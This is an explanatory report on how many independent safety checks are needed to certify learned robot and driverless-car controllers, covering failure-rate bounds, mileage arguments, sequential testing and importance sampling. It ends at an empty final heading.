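# How many safety checks a learned robot or vehicle controller needs when operating conditions change

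## What a safety check is and what is being counted

A learned controller is a program, trained from data, that turns sensor readings into steering, braking or motor commands. Driverless taxis use such programs, as do many warehouse arms, walking robots and delivery robots. Nobody wrote the rules a learned controller follows, so engineers can't approve it by reading them. Instead, they run it many times, in simulation or in the real world, and people or programs judge what it did. The case for its safety rests largely on the number of runs and failures. The number of runs needed depends on the claim being made, and it is easy to make a claim that the count doesn't support because it measures something else.

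The examples here are an imaginary wheeled robot that delivers parcels along the pavements of one town and a driverless car that carries passengers through a city. Their operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic, objects and people among which the controllers work. For the robot, these might include wet and dry pavements, dogs, pushchairs and vans reversing out of driveways, but not snow. The approved set of conditions is called the operational design domain. A rollout is one complete run of the controller from a starting situation to an end, in simulation or in the world. For the robot, that is one delivery. For the car, it may be a whole trip or, in a simulator, twenty seconds around a junction. What counts as a rollout matters because every failure rate below is per rollout.

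A failure is a rollout that violates the safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates safety properties, which rule out a bad event such as a robot running into someone's ankle, from liveness properties, which require a good event to happen eventually, such as a parcel arriving. One recorded run is enough to show that a safety property was violated. Much of the research on robot arms counts completed tasks, so its success rates don't measure safety, although the same statistical methods apply.

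A check is one judgement, by a person or a program, of whether the controller behaved safely in one situation. The number of checks can differ from the number of rollouts, because a crash sensor and a reviewer may each check the same rollout, while another rollout may go unchecked.

### Three questions a check can serve

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a driveway at dusk and brakes too late for a reversing van. A reviewer watches the recording and marks it unsafe. How useful that mark is depends on the question it is meant to answer.

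*How often does the controller fail?* Each failed rollout adds one to a count, and the answer is that count divided by the total number of rollouts. Corso and colleagues call this failure probability estimation and link it to acceptance and certification. The simplest unbiased estimate uses rollouts without selecting among them, so it includes the uneventful ones.

Checks can also be used to find the conditions in which a controller is safe. Each check is then a point on a map whose axes might be daylight, the robot's speed and its distance from a van. The tester chooses each point, and would learn little from running the next hundred checks on empty pavements at noon. Falsification is a closely related method that deliberately searches for a situation that makes the system fail. It can uncover unknown failure modes, but it doesn't show how often those failures would occur in normal operation.

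In some safety checks, an expert has to supply the action the controller should have taken, such as "stop at the kerb", rather than just label its behaviour "unsafe". Engineers then feed that action back into training. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) trained the controller of a four-legged outdoor robot with DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for the situations the learner reached, and training repeats.

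Each question has its own sample complexity, which is the number of checks needed to reach an answer with a stated accuracy and confidence. For the tally, that number depends on how small a failure rate one wants to rule out, not on how complicated the controller is. For the map, it depends on how intricate the border between safe and unsafe conditions is. For the corrections, it depends on how many kinds of situation the controller can get into, including those reached only after an earlier mistake. A company with 10,000 expert corrections does not have 10,000 entries in its tally, because the experts were probably looking at the hard moments.

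### What "p is below ε with 95% confidence" means

The failure probability, p, is the chance that a rollout drawn from the stated operating conditions ends in failure. If F is 1 for a rollout that fails and 0 otherwise, then p is the average of F over all rollouts the conditions could produce, weighted by their likelihood. Nobody can observe p directly. The tolerance, ε, is the largest failure probability the claim allows, or the largest error if the claim is about a classifier that sorts situations into safe and unsafe. The confidence, 1−δ, is the guaranteed chance that the test procedure does not support a false claim, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

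The usual guarantees also require the tester to draw each test independently from one fixed distribution, which statisticians call i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling. For the delivery robot, the tester could write a slip of paper for every delivery in an ordinary year, with its route, hour and weather, then draw a slip from a hat, run that delivery, put the slip back and draw again. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same scheme for robot arms, with a distribution over objects, lighting, table textures and starting positions. It requires an interval that contains the controller's true average performance with a chosen confidence. The paper notes that the interval from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but is of little use, so a confidence level also needs a tolerance.

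*Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory for robot controllers, treats each rollout as an independent trial with a fixed, unknown probability of success. In the laboratory, an operator has to reset and randomise the scene by hand before every real run, because the assumption fails without the reset. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, has robots do a series of jobs in one continuous run. Each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so a misplaced crate can spoil the next five. Counting those jobs as separate observations will understate the uncertainty, so the paper calls for counting whole runs or modelling the dependence between jobs.

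The claim that the robot's p is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence means that the tester used a procedure that would have at most a 5% chance of producing this claim if p were 1 in 1,000 or more. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular robot is good enough. Calculating that probability requires a starting assumption about how likely each value of p is. *Memory Without Curation* assumes that every success rate is equally likely before the first run, then updates on the results.

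The failure rate a tester observes can be much lower than the upper bound the tester can claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot controller that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. The observed success rate is 76%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only 64.1%. In this report's terms, 24% of rollouts failed, and the tester can claim only that the failure probability p is below about 36%.

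A true claim that p is below 1 in 1,000 still leaves a lot out. The claim is per rollout, so a fleet that makes 2,000 deliveries a day with p just under 1 in 1,000 will still fail about twice a day. It is also an average. If one car trip in 2,000 meets a school bus that is letting children off, and the car does the wrong thing every time, those failures add only 1 in 2,000 to p, so the claim can still be correct. The claim doesn't reflect severity either, since a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian each count as one failure. *Physical AI* states explicitly that the bound doesn't apply to conditions that differ from the tested ones. The bound also depends on the rollouts having been judged correctly, whether by a person or a machine.

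### Who or what does the checking

Automated checks are fast and cost less than human checks, but they miss problems their makers did not think of. Human checkers also make mistakes. The ratings below are rough.

| Check | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detector | Almost nothing per rollout | None | Misses dangerous behaviour without contact |
| Formal specification | Expert time to write, then almost nothing | Seconds | Misses whatever the formula omits |
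| Simulator with an automatic judge | Computing time | Seconds to hours | Simulated world differs from the real one |
| Safety driver on board | One trained person per vehicle | None | Takes over too late, or too early to see what would have happened |
| Reviewer of recordings | Minutes of a trained person's time | Hours to weeks | Tires, disagrees with colleagues, lacks what the camera missed |
| Remote staff | One person shared among vehicles | Seconds, while the vehicle waits | Judges quickly from a partial view |

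A collision detector can miss traffic violations. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had used video from cameras on its buses to document 23 cases of driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, passing the buses illegally. Waymo's chief safety officer said there were no collisions in these events, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If he is right, a count of collisions would have missed all of them.

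A detector can also register a failure that another judge might excuse. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the road. The child had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had been travelling at 17 mph and had braked. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A reviewer may fail this rollout if the question is whether there was a collision, but pass it if the question is whether a careful driver could have avoided one, so a failure rate means little unless its publisher states which question was used.

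Formal specifications at least put the definition in writing. Corso and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. A rule might require the delivery robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from the nearest person at all times. A program can check every rollout against this rule and return a pass or fail along with a margin, called robustness. Here the margin is the robot's closest distance to anyone minus 0.5, so a run with a closest distance of 0.7 metres scores +0.2 and one with 0.3 metres scores −0.2. The margin shows near misses that a pass or fail alone would hide. But on a real pavement the distances come from the robot's own sensors, so the margin doesn't account for anyone the sensors miss.

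A simulator produces both the rollouts and the data for judging them. Simulated rollouts are also easier to run than hardware ones, so researchers can run more of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites one team's protocol of 50 rollouts on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, controller and condition.

Human judgement is not fully reliable either. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, and its software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent's incorrect answer, "No", overrode the controller's cautious stop, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

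Such errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer catches every failure but wrongly flags one safe rollout in 1,000. In 100,000 rollouts, the reviewer will flag about 10 real failures and 100 safe rollouts, so the raw count will be about eleven times too high. A second, slower review of the flagged cases can correct this. Misses are worse, because nobody reviews a rollout again after it passes. A check that misses half of all failures halves the measured rate, and running ten times as many rollouts under the same check makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

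### Proof and sampling

A formal proof is another way to establish safety, and it does not use p or δ. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts a test, which settles one input, with a formal proof, which settles every input in a region. A program called a verifier looks for any input in the region that makes the network break a given rule, and if it can show that none exists, the rule holds throughout the region. For a moving machine, the proof must also cover where each action leads. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car on a race track, described by five numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The designer writes down the equations of motion and the constraint set, which is the set of states in which the car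 must remain (on the track, within its speed limits). The task is then to find a safe set inside the constraint set, from which some steering and acceleration can always keep the car in the safe set. This method requires someone to write the equations of motion, which nobody can do for some hazards, such as a child behind a parked van.

Size is the other obstacle. The verification problem is NP-complete, so with every known method, computing time explodes in the worst case as networks grow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which the leading tools compete. One for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and the property to prove is only that small changes to the pixels of a given picture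 do not change the label. For networks that steer a machine over time, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of this kind of proof at hundreds of neurons. Cameras make the proof harder because even a modest range of vehicle positions corresponds to a wide range of possible images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes much of the looseness in the resulting bounds to this.

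Some researchers verify only the part of a controller that they can. Corsi and colleagues let a large model interpret images and instructions, but a tiny network with two layers of 32 units makes the final choice of action. This network also receives the safety sensors' readings. They verify only this network and use a runtime monitor to guard the inputs that the verifier could not certify. This approach suits a rule about distance to obstacles, so it would work well for the delivery robot, but it would not help with a school bus's stop arm because a distance reading cannot identify one.

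Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They draw starting states independently and, for each one, try to prove that the vehicle stays safe for a fixed number of steps under every visual variation an image generator can produce. They then apply a statistical bound to the share of starting states that pass. If all of 1,000 starting states pass, their theorem gives 95% confidence that the vehicle has at least a 95.7% chance of staying safe from a new starting state. The guarantee assumes that the generator can come close to every view the real camera might capture.

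Sampling alone requires much less, because the tester only has to run the controller and judge the result. Corso and colleagues therefore expect networks with millions or billions of parameters to need black-box testing, which examines only the controller's inputs and outputs. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the result is only as reliable as the distribution from which the samples came. Sampling can also require too many tests. Corsi and colleagues call the necessary amount of testing infeasible for systems that must work 99.999% of the time, a failure tolerance of 1 in 100,000.

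## How many independent checks a failure-rate claim needs

To claim a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300,000 rollouts without a failure. This figure holds if the tester draws every rollout independently from the stated operating conditions and every check is correct.

Suppose a controller's failure probability p is exactly ε, the tolerance. Each rollout is safe with probability 1−ε. Because the rollouts are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that n rollouts are all safe is (1−ε)^n. A worse controller has a smaller chance of a clean record. If the tester makes the claim only after n safe rollouts out of n, the chance of a false claim is therefore at most (1−ε)^n, and the confidence level requires

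(1−ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1−ε)). For small ε, −ln(1−ε) is very close to ε, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996. A tolerance of 1% requires 299 rollouts without a failure, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires 2,995. Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires about ten times as many rollouts, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at a 0.1% tolerance increases the number only to 4,603.

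Since 2.996 is nearly 3, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. A controller at that limit would fail three times on average in n tests, and would have about a 5% chance of not failing at all. A fleet of delivery robots that makes 2,000 deliveries a day could finish the 2,995 runs in a day and a half, but if those runs all took place in June, they would not be an independent sample of a year's conditions.

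### Allowing for failures

Requiring zero failures can reject a good controller. A robot with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the tolerated rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 deliveries.

The tester can instead plan to allow one failure. The chance of seeing zero or one failure when p equals ε is (1−ε)^n + nε(1−ε)^(n−1). Setting this chance to 0.05 with ε at 0.1% gives n of about 4,740, which is about 1,750 more rollouts than a test that allows no failures. Each further permitted failure adds another term to the sum.

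| Failures permitted | Rollouts for p below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if p is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% | 46% |

The last column shows that a controller with half the tolerated failure rate is more likely to be rejected than accepted, even when the test permits three failures.

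The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 2,995 clean rollouts, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740, hoping for no more. A controller with p at exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either a clean first batch (5.0%) or one failure in the first batch and a clean extension (2.6%), so the chance of a false claim is 7.6% instead of the planned 5%.

The tester can also use the same calculation in reverse, starting from k failures in n rollouts and solving for the failure rate p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. This value of p is the exact binomial upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. For one failure in 2,995 rollouts, it is about 1 in 630.

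Some recent work on certifying controllers expresses this limit with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) simulates a car overtaking a slower vehicle in the face of oncoming traffic. The car's controller drives normally until a learned estimate of safety drops too low, then hands over to a cautious controller. After k failures in N independent rollouts, the paper's theorem gives the probability of a safe rollout a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution. The 5% point of that distribution equals the exact binomial limit, expressed as a success rate. When k is zero, it reduces to the failure-free bound.

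In one experiment, the car crashed or left the road in 2 of 50 trials (4%), compared with 46% for the ordinary controller alone. From that result, the tester can claim with 95% confidence a safety rate of at most about 88%, which is the 5th percentile of the Beta(48, 3) distribution.

A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every value of p as equally likely gives a slightly different curve, Beta(N−k+1, k+1). The practical difference is tiny. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the Bayesian calculation requires 2,994 clean rollouts instead of 2,995.

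### Picking the best of several controllers

Engineers rarely test just one controller. Suppose a company trains 20 versions for the delivery robot, runs them all through the same 2,995 deliveries and releases one that never failed. If every version had a failure probability p of 1 in 1,000 per delivery, each would have a 5% chance of a clean record. If their failures were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 had a clean record.

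The correction is to add up the chances. With K controllers, the probability that at least one unacceptable controller gets a clean record is no more than K(1−ε)^n. Setting this to δ gives

n ≈ ln(K/δ) / ε.

For 20 versions and a tolerance of 0.1%, this comes to 5,989 rollouts per version. For 1,000 versions, it is about 9,900. The number grows only with the logarithm of K, so testing ten times as many versions adds about 2,300 rollouts per version. The bound holds even when the versions tend to fail on the same deliveries. But K has to include every version the company tried, including those it dropped, and the company must settle the list before testing begins.

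It often takes less testing to choose one controller by any convenient method and then run it on 2,995 new deliveries. The earlier runs don't count towards the claim because they influenced the choice. Tabbara and colleagues similarly use 10,000 simulated states to set the point at which the car switches controllers, then certify the resulting controller on new rollouts.

### The mileage argument

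The best-known use of the failure-free bound concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. They treated each mile as a test. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. With ε at 1.09 in 100 million and 95% confidence, the formula gives

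n ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles,

all without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own by then.

Treating each mile as one test makes almost no difference to the result. If each test were a ten-mile trip, the tolerated failure rate per test would be ten times higher and a tenth as many tests would be needed, so the total would still be 275 million miles. The confidence level matters more. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the distance falls to about 64 million miles.

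A fleet that is only somewhat safer than human drivers would probably fail this test. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles and have only about a 9% chance of none. The report therefore also calculates the distances for fleets that do have failures.

A tester needs to observe about 96 failures to measure a failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, whatever the rate is. The standard error of a count of x failures is about √x, so the 95% margin relative to the count is 1.96/√x, which equals 0.2 when x is about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to accumulate 96 deaths. The delivery robot with a p of 1 in 1,000 would need about 96,000 deliveries for the same precision, 32 times the number needed for the failure-free claim.

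To show that a fleet beats human drivers, the tester has to separate two rates that may be close together. If H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's, the required distance is

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))².

For a fleet that is 20% safer, this gives about 5 billion miles. But a fleet that drove that far would have only an even chance of proving its advantage. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 2.487, which increases the distance to more than 11 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so proving a small improvement takes far more driving. A fleet 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

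| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of proving it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

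The argument is therefore strongest for deaths. A company could plausibly drive enough miles to estimate its crash rate before a full launch, and Kalra and Paddock accept this. They also note that their distances are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. Police reports omit many minor crashes (one estimate is 60% of all crashes), and the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would require even more miles.

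Butler and Finelli, who worked on aircraft software, had made a similar argument more than twenty years earlier in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running without a break. Engineers had hoped to avoid this by running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their small failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli objected that the multiplication assumes the programs fail independently, and that confirming this would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

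Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what someone with no other evidence can conclude from a clean record. Suppose every value of p is equally likely at first, and the delivery robot then completes n deliveries without a failure. The chance that its next n deliveries will also be free of failures is (n+1)/(2n+1), or about one half. By this reasoning, a year without failures gives roughly even odds of another such year, far less confidence than an aircraft maker needs. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a proof or a long record from a very similar system.

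### The numbers of trials that robot researchers use

Laboratory tests of robot arms and hands are much smaller, because people must reset each trial by hand and large controllers run slowly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* examined 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 reported experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 did not state the number of trials. Among the 39 that reported trials per task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10.

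A success rate measured from only ten trials is very uncertain. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each controller ten times per task in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. The 95% margin for a single task was about ±30 percentage points when the success rate was near 50%, and ±19 when it was near 90%. They recommend at least 100 runs to draw conclusions about individual tasks. Averaging over all 1,200 runs gives a much smaller margin, but only for the average success rate across tasks.

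The protocol mentioned earlier, with 50 hardware and 200 simulated rollouts per task and condition, comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real trials in total, and its real-world comparisons were blind. The next table shows what can be concluded from different numbers of trials. Its margins come from the Wilson formula, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends because it gives reasonable results for small samples. For ten trials, the formula gives a slightly narrower margin than the one in *RoboLab*.

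| Trials | 95% margin at a 50% success rate | Upper limit on p after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±20 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±13 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 1.5% |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for safety. A robot arm that goes 50 trials without hitting anyone could still have a 1 in 18 chance of hitting someone on each trial. The Toyota researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between controllers are easiest to see there. They weren't trying to rule out rare failures.

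Even for comparisons, 50 trials may not be enough. The Toyota team compared controllers trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with controllers trained on that one task alone. Under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned controllers did better by a statistically significant margin in two of three real tasks and three of 16 simulated ones. Many of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that 20 trials per controller can't reliably separate success rates that differ by 20 points. To detect a difference of that size, it recommends 57 matched pairs of trials, with both controllers facing the same starting conditions in each pair. This recommendation assumes that exactly one of the two controllers succeeds in 30% of the pairs, but the survey found no measurements of that percentage.

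### Stopping a test early

Running a fixed number of trials wastes effort when the answer is clear halfway through. But a tester who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look good has many chances to be misled by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to a finished test and analysing the results again is a form of p-hacking, or repeating an analysis until it gives the desired result. The extended test in the delivery example did this and had a 7.6% chance of producing a false claim.

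A sequential test allows repeated looks because it budgets for them. The method in Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works like a gambler's account. The tester starts with a score of 1 and runs an old and a new controller in pairs of trials. After each pair, the tester multiplies the score by

1 + ξ × (new result − old result),

where ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, chosen using only earlier trials. If ξ is 0.5 and only the new controller succeeds, the score grows by half. If only the old one succeeds, the score halves. A tie leaves it unchanged.

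If the new controller is no better than the old one, the score can't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new controller better as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20.

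Snyder and colleagues (2026) tried several sequential tests on the Toyota data and compared them with a fixed plan of 2,000 simulated rollouts and 500 hardware rollouts. When they counted only success and failure, the sequential tests used 25–35% fewer simulated rollouts and 16–25% fewer hardware rollouts. Giving partial credit for completed steps raised the savings to about 70% and 45%. STEP, the method from the 2025 paper, needed the fewest trials when results were scored only as success or failure. In the 2025 paper's evaluation, it used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Both papers assume that trials are independent.

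The savings apply to comparing controllers, and they depend on how much the controllers' performance differs. In one simulated task, none of the tests reached a decision within 200 trials per controller, so they saved no trials. Partial credit is also hard to apply to safety, because a robot could keep a larger average distance from pedestrians than its predecessor and still hit them more often.

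The same betting method can test whether the failure rate p is below the tolerance ε, but it can't certify a controller with fewer clean rollouts than the fixed test. Any procedure that accepts a controller after m clean rollouts will wrongly accept one whose failure rate is exactly ε with probability at least (1−ε)^m. For a tolerance of 0.1% and 95% confidence, m must therefore be at least 2,995, whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

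The sequential test lets the tester continue after a failure. Suppose the tester bets that p is 1 in 10,000. Each safe rollout then multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The score reaches 20 after 3,327 rollouts with no failures, or about 5,880 with one. The fixed plans need only 2,995 and 4,740 rollouts, respectively, but the tester has to choose between them in advance. The sequential test also exposes poor controllers quickly. If p is 1%, about one rollout in 100 will fail, and the tester can abandon the attempt after a few hundred.

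## Testing rare dangerous scenarios more often than they occur

Most of the 300,000 failure-free rollouts needed to claim that p is below 1 in 100,000 would be uneventful. In a simulator, the tester can skip these and run mostly dangerous situations, a method called importance sampling. The controller will then fail far more often than in ordinary use, so the tester has to reweight the results to match how often those situations naturally occur.

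### How importance sampling works

Let P(x) be the natural probability of situation x under the stated operating conditions. The tester chooses a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous situations are common, then draws n situations from q and runs the controller in each. As before, F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each outcome gets a weight, w(x) = P(x)/q(x), so a situation that the tester ran 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth. The estimate of p is

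p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ).

On average this equals p, because the q in the weight cancels the q that produced the situation. The cancellation works only if q is above zero wherever the controller can fail. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × (Σ P(x)² F(x) / q(x) − p²),

where the sum runs over all possible situations. Only failures add to it. The variance is small when q is high wherever failures are likely, and it becomes enormous if the controller fails in a fairly common situation that the tester almost never draws. The ideal q would contain only failures, in proportion to their natural frequency. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but a tester who could build that distribution would already know p.

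A cut-in occurs when another vehicle moves into a driverless car's lane close ahead. If cut-ins occur in 1 of 10,000 situations, and the car fails in 1 of 100 cut-ins and never otherwise, its failure probability p is one in a million. With n random test runs, the standard error of the estimate relative to p is √((1−p)/(np)), so a relative error of 10% requires n ≈ 100/p, or about 100 million runs.

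If the tester runs only cut-ins, every run has the same weight of 1/10,000. That weight scales the estimate and its error equally, so the relative error depends only on the failure rate within cut-ins:

n = 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900.

Both tests would produce about 100 failures, so they are equally precise, but the second would do so about 10,000 times faster. The saving also applies when the tester sees no failures. If the car handles 299 random cut-ins without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of them, and therefore that p is below one in a million. Random testing would need about 3 million clean runs for the same claim.

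### Wrong frequencies and unseen failures

The 9,900 runs don't measure how often cut-ins happen, so that figure has to come from traffic data. If cut-ins actually occur in 3 of 10,000 situations, p is three in a million, but the tester still reports one in a million with a relative error of 10%. More runs would shrink the reported error but leave the estimate at a third of the true value. The same weighting can adapt old tests to new operating conditions, but it also requires correct frequencies.

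Suppose the car also fails in 2 of every million situations other than cut-ins, perhaps because it misreads a temporary road sign. The true p is again about three in a million, but a test made up entirely of cut-ins will never reveal these other failures.

The tester can guard against this by also running some ordinary traffic. If the tester runs 9,900 cut-ins and 9,900 ordinary situations, each ordinary situation has a weight of about 2, because half of the tests represent nearly all natural driving. The test can now catch the other failures, but the chance that even one will appear is only 2%. If one does, it adds 2/19,800 to the estimate, or about 1 in 10,000, which is more than 30 times the true p. The estimate is still right on average, but most individual estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

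### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

A cut-in test needs only a few numbers, such as the gap and the difference in speed. A drive through a city involves dozens of vehicles that act many times a minute, and its weight is the product of the weights of all their actions, which can vary enormously between runs. Suppose a nearby car has a natural chance of 1 in 1,000 of cutting in at each of ten moments, and the tester raises it to 1 in 2. A run has a weight of 0.002 if the car cuts in at the first moment, but about 1,000 if it never cuts in. A single failure in a run where the car never cuts in would therefore dominate the estimate.

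In 2023, a University of Michigan team that included Shuo Feng limited this problem by training simulated background vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. According to Mcity, the university's test facility for driverless cars, the training discarded long stretches in which everyone behaved as expected and kept moments such as another driver running a red light. The team reported that tests with these vehicles ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than tests in natural traffic, without biasing the estimate.

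Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a full test on this idea in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They simulate natural traffic from recorded driving. At each moment, they score every possible action of every nearby vehicle by multiplying the chance that a human driver would take it by the chance that it would lead to a crash. The vehicle with the highest total score becomes the challenger, and the simulator makes its dangerous actions more likely. The other vehicles keep their natural behaviour, so their weights are 1 and the product of the weights stays manageable.

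The tester treats the car as a black box, so the second factor in each score comes from a model of human driving. If the car fails in a situation where a human wouldn't, that situation will score too low and the simulator will rarely create it. The variance formula gives large values in these cases.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. In about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity track, the program crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so its crash rate was about 1,000 times higher. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular angle. The developers then fixed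 the fault.

This result doesn't show that the method can measure very low crash rates. At one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would reach a 10% relative error in about 33,000 miles. The speed-up matters for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 33 million miles. The paper cites earlier work for its speed-up of "orders of magnitude". The team also gave the program the true positions of all other vehicles, so the measured rate excludes crashes that camera or lidar errors would have caused.

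In the natural traffic model, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the Michigan records. But the method in Part I adjusts the simulated drivers' errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, until the crashes match real statistics. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model would also accurately represent how people drive around a driverless car.

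Crash data are scarce, which makes such models hard to build. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate normal from risky behaviour inside a learned model, so that simulated drivers and pedestrians can shift smoothly between the two. They report more varied dangerous scenarios than earlier generators produced. To turn those scenarios into a failure rate, a tester would still need to know how often real people behave that way.

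### Approaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare failure rate without a second distribution. The tester defines a series of levels that lead towards the failure, such as the delivery robot coming within 2 metres of a pedestrian, then 1 metre, then half a metre, then touching them. The tester runs ordinary rollouts, records the share that reach the first level, and saves the simulator's state when each one does. New rollouts then start from those saved states with fresh random events, and the tester records the share that reach the second level. The process repeats until some rollouts fail. Multiplying the shares together gives the estimate of p.

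If one rollout in ten passes each of six levels, p is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 rollouts per stage, or 32,400 in total, if all the rollouts were independent. Rollouts that start from the same saved state share a history, so the real error is larger.

The method works only if the simulator can restart in the middle of a run and the danger builds gradually. It would suit a robot that drifts too close to people, but not a car that misreads a sign without warning.

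### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

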